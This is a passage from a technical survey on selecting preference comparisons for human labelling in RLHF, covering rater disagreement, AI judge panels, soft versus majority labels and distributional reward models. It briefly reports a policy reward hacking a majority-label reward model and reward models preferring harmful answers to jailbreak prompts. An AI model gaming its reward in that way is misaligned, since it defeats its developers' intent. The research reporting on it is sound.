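The data were two sets of social media posts labelled for hate speech. One has 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, each labelled by the same six people. The other has 27,665 posts from the site Gab, each with at least three labels from a pool of 18 raters. Combined entropy did well on both, and vote variance did better on the tweets than on the Gab posts. In one case, vote variance reached an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 52.3 with about 30% of the labels, compared with 55.8 for training on all of them.

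That is the basis for the paper's claim to save up to 70% of the labelling budget. But this saving is relative to labelling everything. A designer needs to know the saving relative to random choice, and the evidence for that is weaker. On the Gab posts, the selection rules were not obviously different from random choice at predicting the majority vote. On the tweets, random choice was slightly better than combined entropy at estimating disagreement. The separate heads helped more than the selection rule did. Even with random queries, they predicted rater disagreement much better than a model with a single output.

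In a preliminary test, Wang and Plank also found that collecting every available rater's label on fewer items generally worked better than collecting one label on each of many items. Their model has to learn what each rater thinks, and several people's labels on the same item show where they differ, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the case for breadth. The method also requires knowing which rater gave each label, and raters must stay long enough to train the model's separate head for each of them. Wang and Plank leave open whether the model's forecasts would apply to a different group of people.

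A reward model that predicts a distribution of scores can forecast disagreement without a separate head for each rater. Suppose it predicts that the difference between raters' scores for answers A and B (A minus B) follows a bell curve with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.2. About 69% of raters would then prefer A. A curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 gives the same 69%, and so forecasts the same disagreement. But in the first case nearly everyone finds the two answers similar, while in the second people feel strongly in both directions. The designer could skip the first pair and request labels for the second. To learn the difference, the model would need graded preferences, because a choice of A or B does not show how strong the rater's preference was.

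### AI raters as a first pass

AI labels are cheap enough that a panel of models can label every pair and leave people only the pairs on which the models disagree. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, 530 human labels cost $44 and 25,000 AI labels cost $29, making an AI label about 70 times cheaper. For three of the four base models tested, classifiers trained on the 25,000 AI labels did better than classifiers trained on a $316 set of human labels.

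The panel's splits are useful only if its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers on questions from ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 human labels per item. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

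The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39 on the main dataset, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. On RewardBench, a set of preference comparisons with known answers, the nine models were equivalent to 2.0 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The best single model did about as well as the panel or better on every dataset.

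*SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI panels to check product labels for online shops, reports a similar figure, with 21 combinations of models and prompts equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Its panel did outperform each of its members. Errors were more alike within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt. Kohli found that family made much less difference, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers, so using several developers' models doesn't guarantee independent errors.

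Kohli's results also give a rough estimate of how well routing would work. On the main dataset of 1,000 questions, the panel was unanimous on 319 and wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). It split on the other 681, and its majority was wrong on 251 of those. Sending every split to people would catch about 90% of the panel's mistakes, compared with 68% if the same number of questions were chosen at random. People would still have to answer more than two thirds of the questions.

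Disagreement within the AI panel is a worse guide to questions that divide people than to AI errors. Its rank correlation with disagreement among the 100 human raters was only 0.30, so a designer who relied on it to find contested comparisons would miss many of them.

Sometimes a split among raters reflects only the order of the answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four families of open models. When they swapped the two answers, 55.4% of the verdicts reversed, more than random choice would produce. The models also favoured answers from their own family by 3 to 8 percentage points, and changing the make-up of the panel changed 18.5% of the outcomes.

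Those models were fairly old, but stronger ones have the same problem. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on human comparisons of where to place an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. Even the most stable model gave inconsistent verdicts on 24% of the pairs when the order changed, and the average was 31%. The models matched the human label (A, B or a tie) only 44% to 50% of the time. A majority vote among all eight was less accurate than a small open model that the researchers trained on the human comparisons. If some human labels are available, training one model on them may help more than adding more judges. At a minimum, each AI rater should see every pair in both orders, so that an effect of order isn't mistaken for disagreement between raters.

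Studies that send preference pairs to people specifically because an AI panel split seem scarce. The closest match is *RLTHF* (2025), in which a single AI labels all the pairs and a reward model trains on those labels. The algorithm then sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model favours the answer the AI chose. Pairs with a large margin are probably labelled correctly, so people check only a tiny sample of them. Most of the human effort goes to pairs at the other end, where the reward model is unsure or prefers the answer the AI rejected, because these are likely to be hard or mislabelled.

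*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) sends conflicting AI outputs to a human jury, but for historical documents rather than preference comparisons. It also cites earlier work that cut costs by 50% to 96% by having people relabel only the items on which a model was least confident. These savings depend on the model having low confidence when it is wrong. In the TikTok study, classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with more than 90% confidence. Classifiers trained on AI labels made 11% to 30% of their errors that confidently with one AI labeller and 21% to 39% with another. People who review only the uncertain cases would miss those errors, so they should also label a random sample of the pairs on which the AI raters agree.

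Raters should also give their own labels before they see the AI's. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites a study in which raters who saw a model's suggestion became more confident and tended to defer to it, but worked no faster. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labels describing a text's speaker, raters saw the models' answers only after making their own judgements.

Before relying on AI raters, a designer can test them on a small sample. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest having at least three people label 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the AI agree with the others, giving the AI a small allowance for its lower cost. The AI passes if, with that allowance, it does significantly better than at least half of the people. On nine of the paper's ten datasets, at least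 one model passed.

An AI rater can pass the test and still be poor at detecting disagreement. If 80% of people would choose A, an AI that always chooses A agrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time, while two people agree only 68% of the time. The AI would do well on the test even though its votes never show that some people prefer B. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for tasks where minority opinions matter.

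### Choosing the rater along with the pair

The same pair can be worth more when one person labels it than when another does, and the price can differ too. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) reviews about 60 methods that drop the usual assumption of a single perfect labeller whose labels all cost the same, and notes that the time a label takes can depend on both the item and the person. A designer should therefore compare the information gained per dollar for each combination of pair and rater.

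Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the two together. They give each rater a reliability β for each subject, such as law or music, and multiply the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by it. The Fisher information from one label then becomes

Fisher information = β² × p(1 − p) × Δ²

where p is that rater's own probability of choosing A and Δ is the difference in features between the answers. The table compares an ordinary rater (β = 1) with an expert (β = 2), for pairs with Δ = 1.

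| Score difference | Ordinary raters who agree | Information from an ordinary rater | Information from an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The expert is worth four ordinary raters on an even split but less than one on a clear pair, where the expert's answer is almost certain in advance. If experts cost three times as much, they are worth the price only when the score difference is below about 0.65, which means that fewer than two thirds of ordinary raters agree. This is one of the better uses of rater disagreement: a split among ordinary raters can show where an expert's time would pay off. (If the aim is only to find the right answer, and not to measure the gap, the expert is more reliable on every pair.)

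The argument depends on experts wanting the same things as everyone else and being more consistent. That is plausible for a mathematical proof, but MultiPref's two experts disagreed on half the comparisons. Sending a dispute about tone or length to an expert may add another opinion without settling it.

D-optimality favours sets of comparisons that cover different features. Liu and colleagues extend it to choose the rater as well as the pair. They prove that, with enough labels, this estimates the reward more precisely than choosing only pairs, only raters, or neither. They also report better reward estimates and better selection among candidate answers in simulations and on several preference datasets, including PRISM. The proof assumes each rater's reliability is known, but in practice designers have to estimate it from past labels. In a later survey, Liu and colleagues note that many other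 methods for choosing raters assume that a person is equally reliable on every subject.

Estimated reliability has a further weakness when people's values differ. The model has a single set of scores, so someone who consistently prefers short answers in a group that likes long ones will seem unreliable. The algorithm will then send that person fewer queries, and the reward model will learn even less about what they want. Gruber and colleagues describe an alternative that chooses raters so that the labels represent the range of views in the population. A simpler safeguard is to assign some queries to raters at random.

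## Training on comparisons that raters dispute

Suppose that 20% of the comparisons in a pool divide people 60:40 and the rest divide them 95:5. If raters label a random batch once each, 12% of the labels will favour the less popular answer. If a selection rule sends them only the contested comparisons, the figure rises to 40%. The reward model then learns mainly from disputed comparisons, so what it learns depends heavily on how engineers turn a split vote into a training target.

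### Majority, single and soft labels

When 60% of people prefer A to B, engineers can train the reward model on the majority's choice, on one rater's choice, or on the share of votes for A, which is called a soft label. The slope of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to A's reward minus B's is p − y, where p is the model's predicted probability that a rater prefers A, and y is the label (1 for A, 0 for B, or the share of votes for A). Training therefore widens A's lead over B when p is below y and narrows it when p is above y.

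| Label | y | Slope when A leads by 0.41 | Slope when A leads by 2 | Lead with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | −0.40 | −0.12 | No limit |
| Single | 1 (60% of the time) or 0 | −0.40 or +0.60 (average 0) | −0.12 or +0.88 (average +0.28) | 0.41, averaged over many similar pairs |
| Soft | 0.6 | 0 | +0.28 | 0.41 |

A majority label discards the split among raters, so a disputed comparison gets the same training target as a unanimous one. Training then keeps widening the reward gap between the two responses until other data counteracts it or training ends. Small panels make this worse because their majority can differ from that of the wider pool. If 40% of raters prefer B, a random panel of three will favor B 35% of the time.

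If raters split 60:40 on a comparison, collecting one label per pair preserves that ratio on average but turns the disagreement into label noise. A model trained on many similar pairs can recover the ratio, but with only a few, a large network may memorise the answer each rater happened to give.

With a soft label for a 60:40 vote, the loss is lowest at p = 0.6, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. A 95:5 vote would give a gap of 2.94. Disagreement therefore appears only as a smaller gap, which does not show why the raters disagreed.

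Even a small reward gap d can lead to a policy that strongly favors one answer. Under the usual objective, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving A instead of B by e^(d/τ), where τ is the weight of the KL penalty. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the best policy gives A 60% of the time when τ = 1. When τ = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the policy gives A 98% of the time.

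*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares the three kinds of label for classifiers. When each item had labels from many raters, soft labels and labels fed to the model one rater at a time worked equally well. Both had an average calibration error (the gap between predicted and actual frequencies) of 0.019, compared with 0.082 for majority labels. When each item had only a few raters, the one-at-a-time labels predicted people's votes better than soft labels in all 12 tests. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), a study of small image classifiers, found that soft labels improved calibration mostly on items that people disagreed about. The choice of label therefore probably matters most for the pairs that a contested-first rule selects.

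The evidence for reward models is more mixed. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley–Terry models on several datasets with split votes. When trained on MultiPref, models using majority labels had higher accuracy than those using soft labels on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%), but lower accuracy (57.1% against 59.3%) and clearly worse predicted probabilities on PPE-P. When trained on HelpSteer3, models using majority labels did worse on both benchmarks. The researchers also trained policies against the MultiPref models, and the majority-label model soon led to reward hacking.

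### Experiments on agreement in the training data

The most direct test of training on disputed pairs is in Gooding and Mansoor's *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They started from 64,832 human judgements of paired summaries of Reddit posts and kept the pairs that more than one person had judged. On one pair, 22 raters had split 11 to 11, and on another, all 22 had chosen the same summary. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One set had the pairs with the lowest agreement, one had those with the highest, one mixed levels of agreement, and one was selected at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 random comparisons.

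The mixed set gave the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set gave the least accurate by a clear margin. The table shows the rank correlation between each model's scores and expert ratings of news summaries.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
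| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor suggest that models learn superficial features from easy pairs and subtler qualities, such as relevance, from harder ones. That may be right, but the random and mixed sets had similar levels of agreement and still differed greatly on factual consistency, so much of the variation in the table may have other causes. The poor result for the low-agreement set is easier to trust, because the summariser trained with that model was also the worst. Their loss function requires a winner and a loser for every pair, so the experiment doesn't show how well soft labels would have worked.

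Zhang and colleagues tested whether a reward model can distinguish pairs that raters dispute from pairs they agree on. They trained Bradley–Terry models on either majority labels or all the individual raters' labels, then measured the average probability each model assigned to the response it scored higher, using about 500 new comparisons per dataset.

| Comparison | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all labels |
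|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Raters agree on a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Raters disagree | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Training on every label made the models' predictions less confident on all pairs, including those on which raters agreed. A Bradley–Terry model could in principle assign smaller score gaps to disputed pairs, but these models hadn't learned to identify them. One possible reason is that the answers in a disputed pair often differ in obvious ways, such as length or refusal, and such differences tend to produce large score gaps.

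This is a problem for any selection rule that takes a small score gap as a sign of dispute. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the gap identified pairs with strong preferences on both sides, using AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random disputed pair above a random agreed one. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. AI judges were similarly poor at recognizing disputed pairs. On MultiPref, they named a winner for 74% of the disputed pairs and 73% of the agreed ones.

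*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues for avoiding close pairs altogether. It defines preference difference as the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers, so the measure does not use rater votes. Lin, Lu and colleagues considered measuring the votes directly, but estimating an even split to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 97 labels per pair.

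Lin and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a single label distorts the loss. If the label names the more popular answer, the loss differs from its ideal value by (1 − p) × d, where p is the share of raters who prefer that answer and d is the reward gap between the two answers. They average the two factors separately, which makes pairs with large gaps look best. But in their own model the gap determines p, and the product is 0.16 for a pair that splits raters 60:40, 0.28 for 80:20 and 0.15 for 95:5. By this measure, moderately clear pairs distort the loss more than contested ones, so the theory gives little reason to remove the closest pairs.

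The experiments are better evidence. Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of about 160,000 comparisons, then retrained it on only the pairs with the largest gaps. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies' answers against those people had preferred. The table shows each policy's win rate.

| Language model | All data | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
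|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 65% | 62% | 70% (using 40% of the data) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 80% | 90% (using 60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 69% | 75% (using 50%) |

The large-gap subsets performed best each time, although the researchers picked the best subset size after seeing the results. For Mistral, a random subset also beat the full data by more than four points, so differences of that size may be due to chance. Reward models trained on the smallest-gap pairs were less than 50% accurate. But filtering too strictly also worsened results, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the model learning an overly simple preference. By itself, their method doesn't reduce labelling costs, because it discards pairs after people have labelled them.

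### "Preference variance" is a different quantity

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates preference variance from a reward model's predictions, without raters, although the name suggests rater disagreement. For each prompt, the researchers generated five answers, scored them with one reward model, and calculated for every pair the predicted probability that one answer would be preferred to the other. Preference variance is the variance of those probabilities around 0.5.

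Since p(1 − p) = 0.25 − (p − 0.5)², averaging over the pairs gives

predicted rater disagreement = 0.25 − preference variance

as long as the reward model predicts raters' votes correctly. If three answers all score 0, the model predicts even splits, so the preference variance is 0 and the predicted rater disagreement is 0.25. If they score 2, 0 and −2, the preference variance is 0.17 and the predicted rater disagreement is only 0.08. Choosing prompts with high preference variance therefore means choosing those on which raters should disagree least.

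Guo and colleagues prove that prompts with low preference variance can produce only small updates in direct preference optimization (DPO). The proof gives only an upper limit on update size, so high variance doesn't guarantee large updates. In experiments with two language models and two datasets, training on the half of prompts with the highest variance beat training on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that adjusts for answer length.

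In another test, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a raw win rate of 37.0%, compared with a peak of 36.5% for the full dataset. The paper describes the labels in this test as human, but GPT-4 produced the labels in the dataset, UltraFeedback. Either way, these results support choosing prompts whose answers differ clearly in quality, and provide no evidence for querying contested pairs.

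### What a split can mean

Researchers disagree about what a split among raters usually means, partly because they have different kinds of question in mind.

Raters sometimes disagree because some of them make mistakes, which enough votes will average out. In the project that produced Gooding and Mansoor's summaries, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% after discussing them. Such a large rise is hard to explain unless people had missed things, although discussion can also create conformity. If each rater has an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority of 101 raters will be right about 98% of the time. When disagreement comes from such mistakes, the majority label is a sensible training target, and extra votes are worth paying for if a wrong label would do serious harm.

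*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) explains when this view fits. Raters sometimes act as an extension of the designers, applying the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. In that role, disagreement among raters is noise, and the designers can overrule any label they think is wrong. Raters can also supply evidence about facts, and a majority vote is again defensible in that case.

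A split may instead mean that several answers are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three raters per prompt. When asked about Malaysia's independence, for example, a chatbot might reasonably give 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two answers had majority support. Forcing raters to choose between them would have produced a disagreement even though most raters accepted each one.

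The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because raters accepted 65% of all answers. If each rating had independently had a 65% chance of being an acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported answers. The study does show that raters often accept more than one answer when the interface lets them. Designers can offer a "both are fine" option or ask about each answer separately. Once most raters accept both answers, designers have little reason to pay for more votes on which is better.

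Other splits reflect conflicting values. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported keeping privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous groups) and 48% favoured equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians favoured equal treatment. Carelessness or indifference would not easily produce differences that follow group lines this closely. On this view, queries should go to a representative panel, and each comparison needs only enough votes to estimate how opinion divides.

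The most sceptical view is that some raters have no stable preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time. In their own analysis, one rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently. On pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

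Ghafouri and colleagues accept that ordinary noise models can handle inconsistent judgements when these depend on which legitimate consideration comes to mind, but not when they are meaningless answers or reactions to wording. In the first case, if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, a reward model can learn a weak preference for A. For the other cases, Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out the labels improves reward models. Designers can vary the wording or order when collecting repeat labels. If raters' answers keep changing, adding raters will only improve the estimate of the noise.

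### Why more labels cannot settle a conflict of values

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. For the others, knowing about the grant may determine whether they can afford college.

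Suppose that 80% of users each lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant. If the other 20% each gain 10 units, the average benefit of mentioning it is 1.2 units. If they each gain only 2, the average is −0.4. In both cases, 80% of raters would choose against mentioning the grant. Collecting 10,000 labels instead of 100 would reduce the standard error of that share from 4 percentage points to 0.4, but it wouldn't show which case is true.

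Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when the data omit something that affects raters' choices, such as their income, even unlimited comparisons cannot always show which answer has the highest average benefit. Asking how strongly people prefer an answer would help, but one rater's "much better" may not equal another's. Even with perfect measurements of benefits, designers would have to decide whether to add them up. Adding them up protects the low-income students here, but it could give too much influence to any small group with extreme preferences.

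This decision is implicit in standard training. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on uniformly random pairs ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it wins against all the others. This gives raters who want to influence the result a reason to misreport their preferences.

That proof assumes random pairs, and a rule for selecting pairs can change which answer comes first. Suppose that 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another 40% rank them B, C, A, and 5% rank them C, A, B. The votes are 60:40 for A over B, 55:45 for A over C, and 95:5 for B over C. With equal numbers of labels on all three pairs, B gets the highest learned reward, 0.29 above A. If the rule queries only the two contested pairs, A–B and A–C, A gets the highest reward, 0.41 above B, because the labels no longer include the nearly unanimous votes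 for B over C. Mixing in some random comparisons would reduce this distortion.

### Reward models that represent the split

Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In its simplest form, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

chance of preferring A to B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. In both, a wide range represents differences between raters or between the standards they applied, and it doesn't shrink to a point as data accumulate. It is therefore a form of label noise and not model uncertainty.

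The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They didn't give the model labels showing which standard raters had used. Differences between answers explained 89% of the variance in scores when the model trained only on the helpfulness data and 77% when it trained only on the harmlessness data, but 53% when it trained on both. This drop revealed the conflicting standards in the combined data.

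They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25% of them. The fixed-score version preferred it on 32% when ranking answers by their average score, but on only 13% when ranking them by the bottom 1% of their range. The improvement came from penalising answers with uncertain scores, since representing the disagreement did not make the model safer by itself.

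On MultiPref, where real raters disagree, Zhang and colleagues found that the original bell-curve method chose the answer that raters preferred only 53% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.55 for spotting disputed pairs. Their own version also learns from ties and from how strongly raters prefer an answer, and it allows for raters judging similar answers alike. It chose the preferred answer 66% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.62. It finds disputes better than a Bradley–Terry model does, but is still far from reliable.

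A further difficulty is that comparisons can't fix the scale. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted votes unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. Fang and colleagues solve this with anchor labels, which record whether an answer is above a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the shares of raters who place an answer above each threshold, converted to standard normal scores. Then

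σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

The table applies this to two invented answers, with thresholds at −1 and 1.

| Answer | Above the low threshold | Above the high threshold | Mean | Standard deviation | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 43% | 0.65 | 1.96 | −1.86 |
| B | 95% | 10% | 0.12 | 0.68 | −0.75 |

The formula predicts that 60% of raters will prefer A. From that split, a Bradley–Terry model would learn only a gap of 0.41. The anchors also show that many people love A but a fifth think it poor, while B is rarely anyone's favourite but seldom disliked. A designer will therefore choose A if ranking by the mean and B if ranking by the 10th percentile.

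In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the anchor labels came from another reward model or an AI judge. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, accuracy after training on MultiPref rose from 71.7% to 80.4% on RewardBench but fell slightly on PPE-P, from 59.3% to 58.2%. None of the baselines received the anchor labels, so part of the gain may come from information in the judge's labels rather than from modelling the variance. The theory also assumes that each anchor label comes from the same varied population as the votes, and a single AI judge can't meet that assumption. Acceptability ratings from people, like those that Chua and colleagues collected, would come closer to meeting it.

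*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a small ensemble in which the share of reward models that score an answer higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, three out of five models would score A higher. The ensemble's disagreement represents rater disagreement by design, whereas in the 2017 algorithm it came from limited data. Each reward model can train its own policy, but someone must decide which policy a user gets.

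Every method in this group leaves the designer to choose a percentile, a threshold or a rule for assigning policies. Coyne argues that when the question is what a community considers offensive, the aim is to estimate how opinion is split, so a vote share is more suitable than a majority label. When raters instead have authority to decide how a system behaves, they need to be a representative or random sample of the public, and how to combine their votes is a question of fairness and legitimacy. Coyne recommends using separate processes for these questions. For example, a designer could take a majority vote on whether an answer is correct, keep the vote shares for tone, and ask a representative panel how the chatbot should handle a disputed political question.

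## Testing the selection rule against random sampling

A selection rule is worth using only if it produces a better reward model than random sampling does on the same budget. Most published tests are of ensemble disagreement. Few test rater disagreement directly, and the closest one uses photographs instead of preference comparisons.

### Ensemble disagreement on human comparisons

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested ensemble disagreement on 92,858 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The comparisons were already labeled, so they hid the labels. For each query, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one picked by the selection rule being tested, up to a total of 4,096 labels.

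The researchers compared random choice with three rules for choosing which comparisons to query. The first picked the comparison with the highest ensemble disagreement, and the second picked the one with a prediction closest to even odds. The third used Thompson sampling, which chooses an ensemble member at random and takes the candidate that member gives the highest reward. Over five runs, no rule did significantly better than random choice. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and when the researchers tested the reward models on summaries of news articles.

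The test could easily have missed a small benefit. The reward models had 417 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Even when trained on all the labels, they agreed with raters on only 62% of test comparisons (95% confidence interval ±3 points). Guessing gives 50%, so there was little room for a better choice of 4,096 labels to improve agreement.

One of Gleave and Irving's two conjectures about the failure is that label noise varies greatly between comparisons and is often large enough to obscure model uncertainty. A rule that selects predictions near even odds would then select comparisons on which raters' choices are nearly random. This could explain why that rule failed, but ensemble disagreement is supposed to exclude label noise, and it did no better.

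They also conjecture that the ensemble members were too alike. Each member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer, and was trained on a random half of the labels, so the members shared many of the pretrained model's mistakes. If 30% of raters would choose A and three models predict 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, the ensemble's average is off by 50 percentage points, but its variance is only 0.0003, so a selection rule based on variance would skip the comparison.

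Gleave and Irving tested how well ensemble disagreement tracks error by training a reward model on all the human labels and treating its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions, which let them calculate the exact error on every comparison. The rank correlation between ensemble disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error.

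This supports the view that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were poor, but it doesn't show why. Training the members from different pretrained models would test the conjecture about similarity more directly. If the conjecture is right, designers face a trade-off, because keeping the reward model close to the pretrained one lets fine-tuning work with few labels but also keeps the members alike. Networks trained from scratch, like those in the 2017 robot experiments, can diverge more.

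Even with a correlation of 0.36 between disagreement and error, the rule should have found comparisons on which the model was more wrong than usual. If both followed bell curves, the candidate with the highest disagreement out of 16 would have an expected error about 0.64 standard deviations above average. Another possible reason the rule didn't help is that the comparisons with the largest errors are not the most useful ones to label.

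### Simulated labels and crowd labels

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* has a stronger statistical design. Its experiments covered 12 control tasks, including running, twirling a pen and crossing a maze. Each run started with eight labels and added 60 more from a pool of 150,000 candidate pairs. Each run was repeated with 12 random seeds. All methods used the same training and test split, with 3,000 test pairs.

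A program generated the main labels, all from the same reward function. According to one passage, it always chose the behaviour with the higher total reward, but according to the implementation details, it sampled each label using the Bradley–Terry formula, which made roughly 5% to 15% of the labels wrong.

The researchers tested five ways of representing model uncertainty, each with random queries and with queries chosen by information gain. They measured how well the reward model predicted the test labels over the whole run, using the normalised area under the log-likelihood curve.

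| Source of model uncertainty | Gain over random queries | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation, a bell curve around the trained weights | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Kalman filter on a small subspace of the weights | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout, which switches off random parts of one network | −0.02 | 0.825 |

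Choosing queries instead of sampling them at random clearly helped the ensemble. But the Kalman filter, the paper's own method, beat the ensemble by 0.05 when both used chosen queries, and it lost only about 0.01 when its queries were random. The filter with random queries therefore did better than the ensemble with chosen ones. Improving the reward model might help a designer more than improving the selection rule.

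The researchers then replaced information gain with disagreement among the sampled models, the 2017 criterion. With this rule, the two most accurate methods did no better than with random queries. On one pen-twirling task and one maze task, the filter did much worse with queries chosen this way. The ensemble's gain in the table may therefore not carry over to every rule based on model uncertainty.

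The researchers suggest that choosing queries didn't help any method on the crowd-sourced human labels because the crowd's preferences conflicted, and their models could not represent that conflict. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The methods fitted those labels so poorly that perhaps no choice of 60 queries would have helped, and with only five runs per task, chance could hide a small gain. A better test would have one person label a pool of comparisons and many people label the same pool, then check whether the advantage of chosen queries disappears only with the crowd's labels.

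The researchers also trained policies on the reward models learned from simulated labels. The policies performed about equally well whichever of the five methods had chosen the queries, so the differences in the reward models' accuracy mostly didn't matter. A designer benefits from a more accurate reward model only if it leads to a better policy.

### Selecting images by the raters' true disagreement

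*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* tests rater disagreement itself, though on images. It uses seven collections of photographs, of subjects such as plankton and trees, in which several people labelled every image. The researchers could therefore calculate each image's true label noise (the entropy of its votes) and give it to the selection rule, so the rule did not have to estimate it. They also calculated the model's true excess error, which is how much worse the model predicts the votes than a perfect model would.

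Most runs started with 500 labelled images and added 500 in each of eight rounds. The table gives test accuracy averaged over the rounds and three seeds. In the three columns marked "majority", each chosen image came with only its most common label, and in the other three it came with the whole distribution of votes.

| Collection | Random, majority | Excess error, majority | Label noise, majority | Random, all votes | Excess error, all votes | Label noise, all votes |
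|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benthic | 65.3% | 60.5% | 58.1% | 69.3% | 68.5% | 62.6% |
| MiceBone | 77.1% | 77.5% | 76.5% | 80.9% | 80.8% | 81.3% |
| Pig | 51.0% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 56.8% | 55.2% | 52.5% |
| Plankton | 87.2% | 85.6% | 80.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 88.9% |
| Treeversity#1 | 77.2% | 74.1% | 72.3% | 81.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
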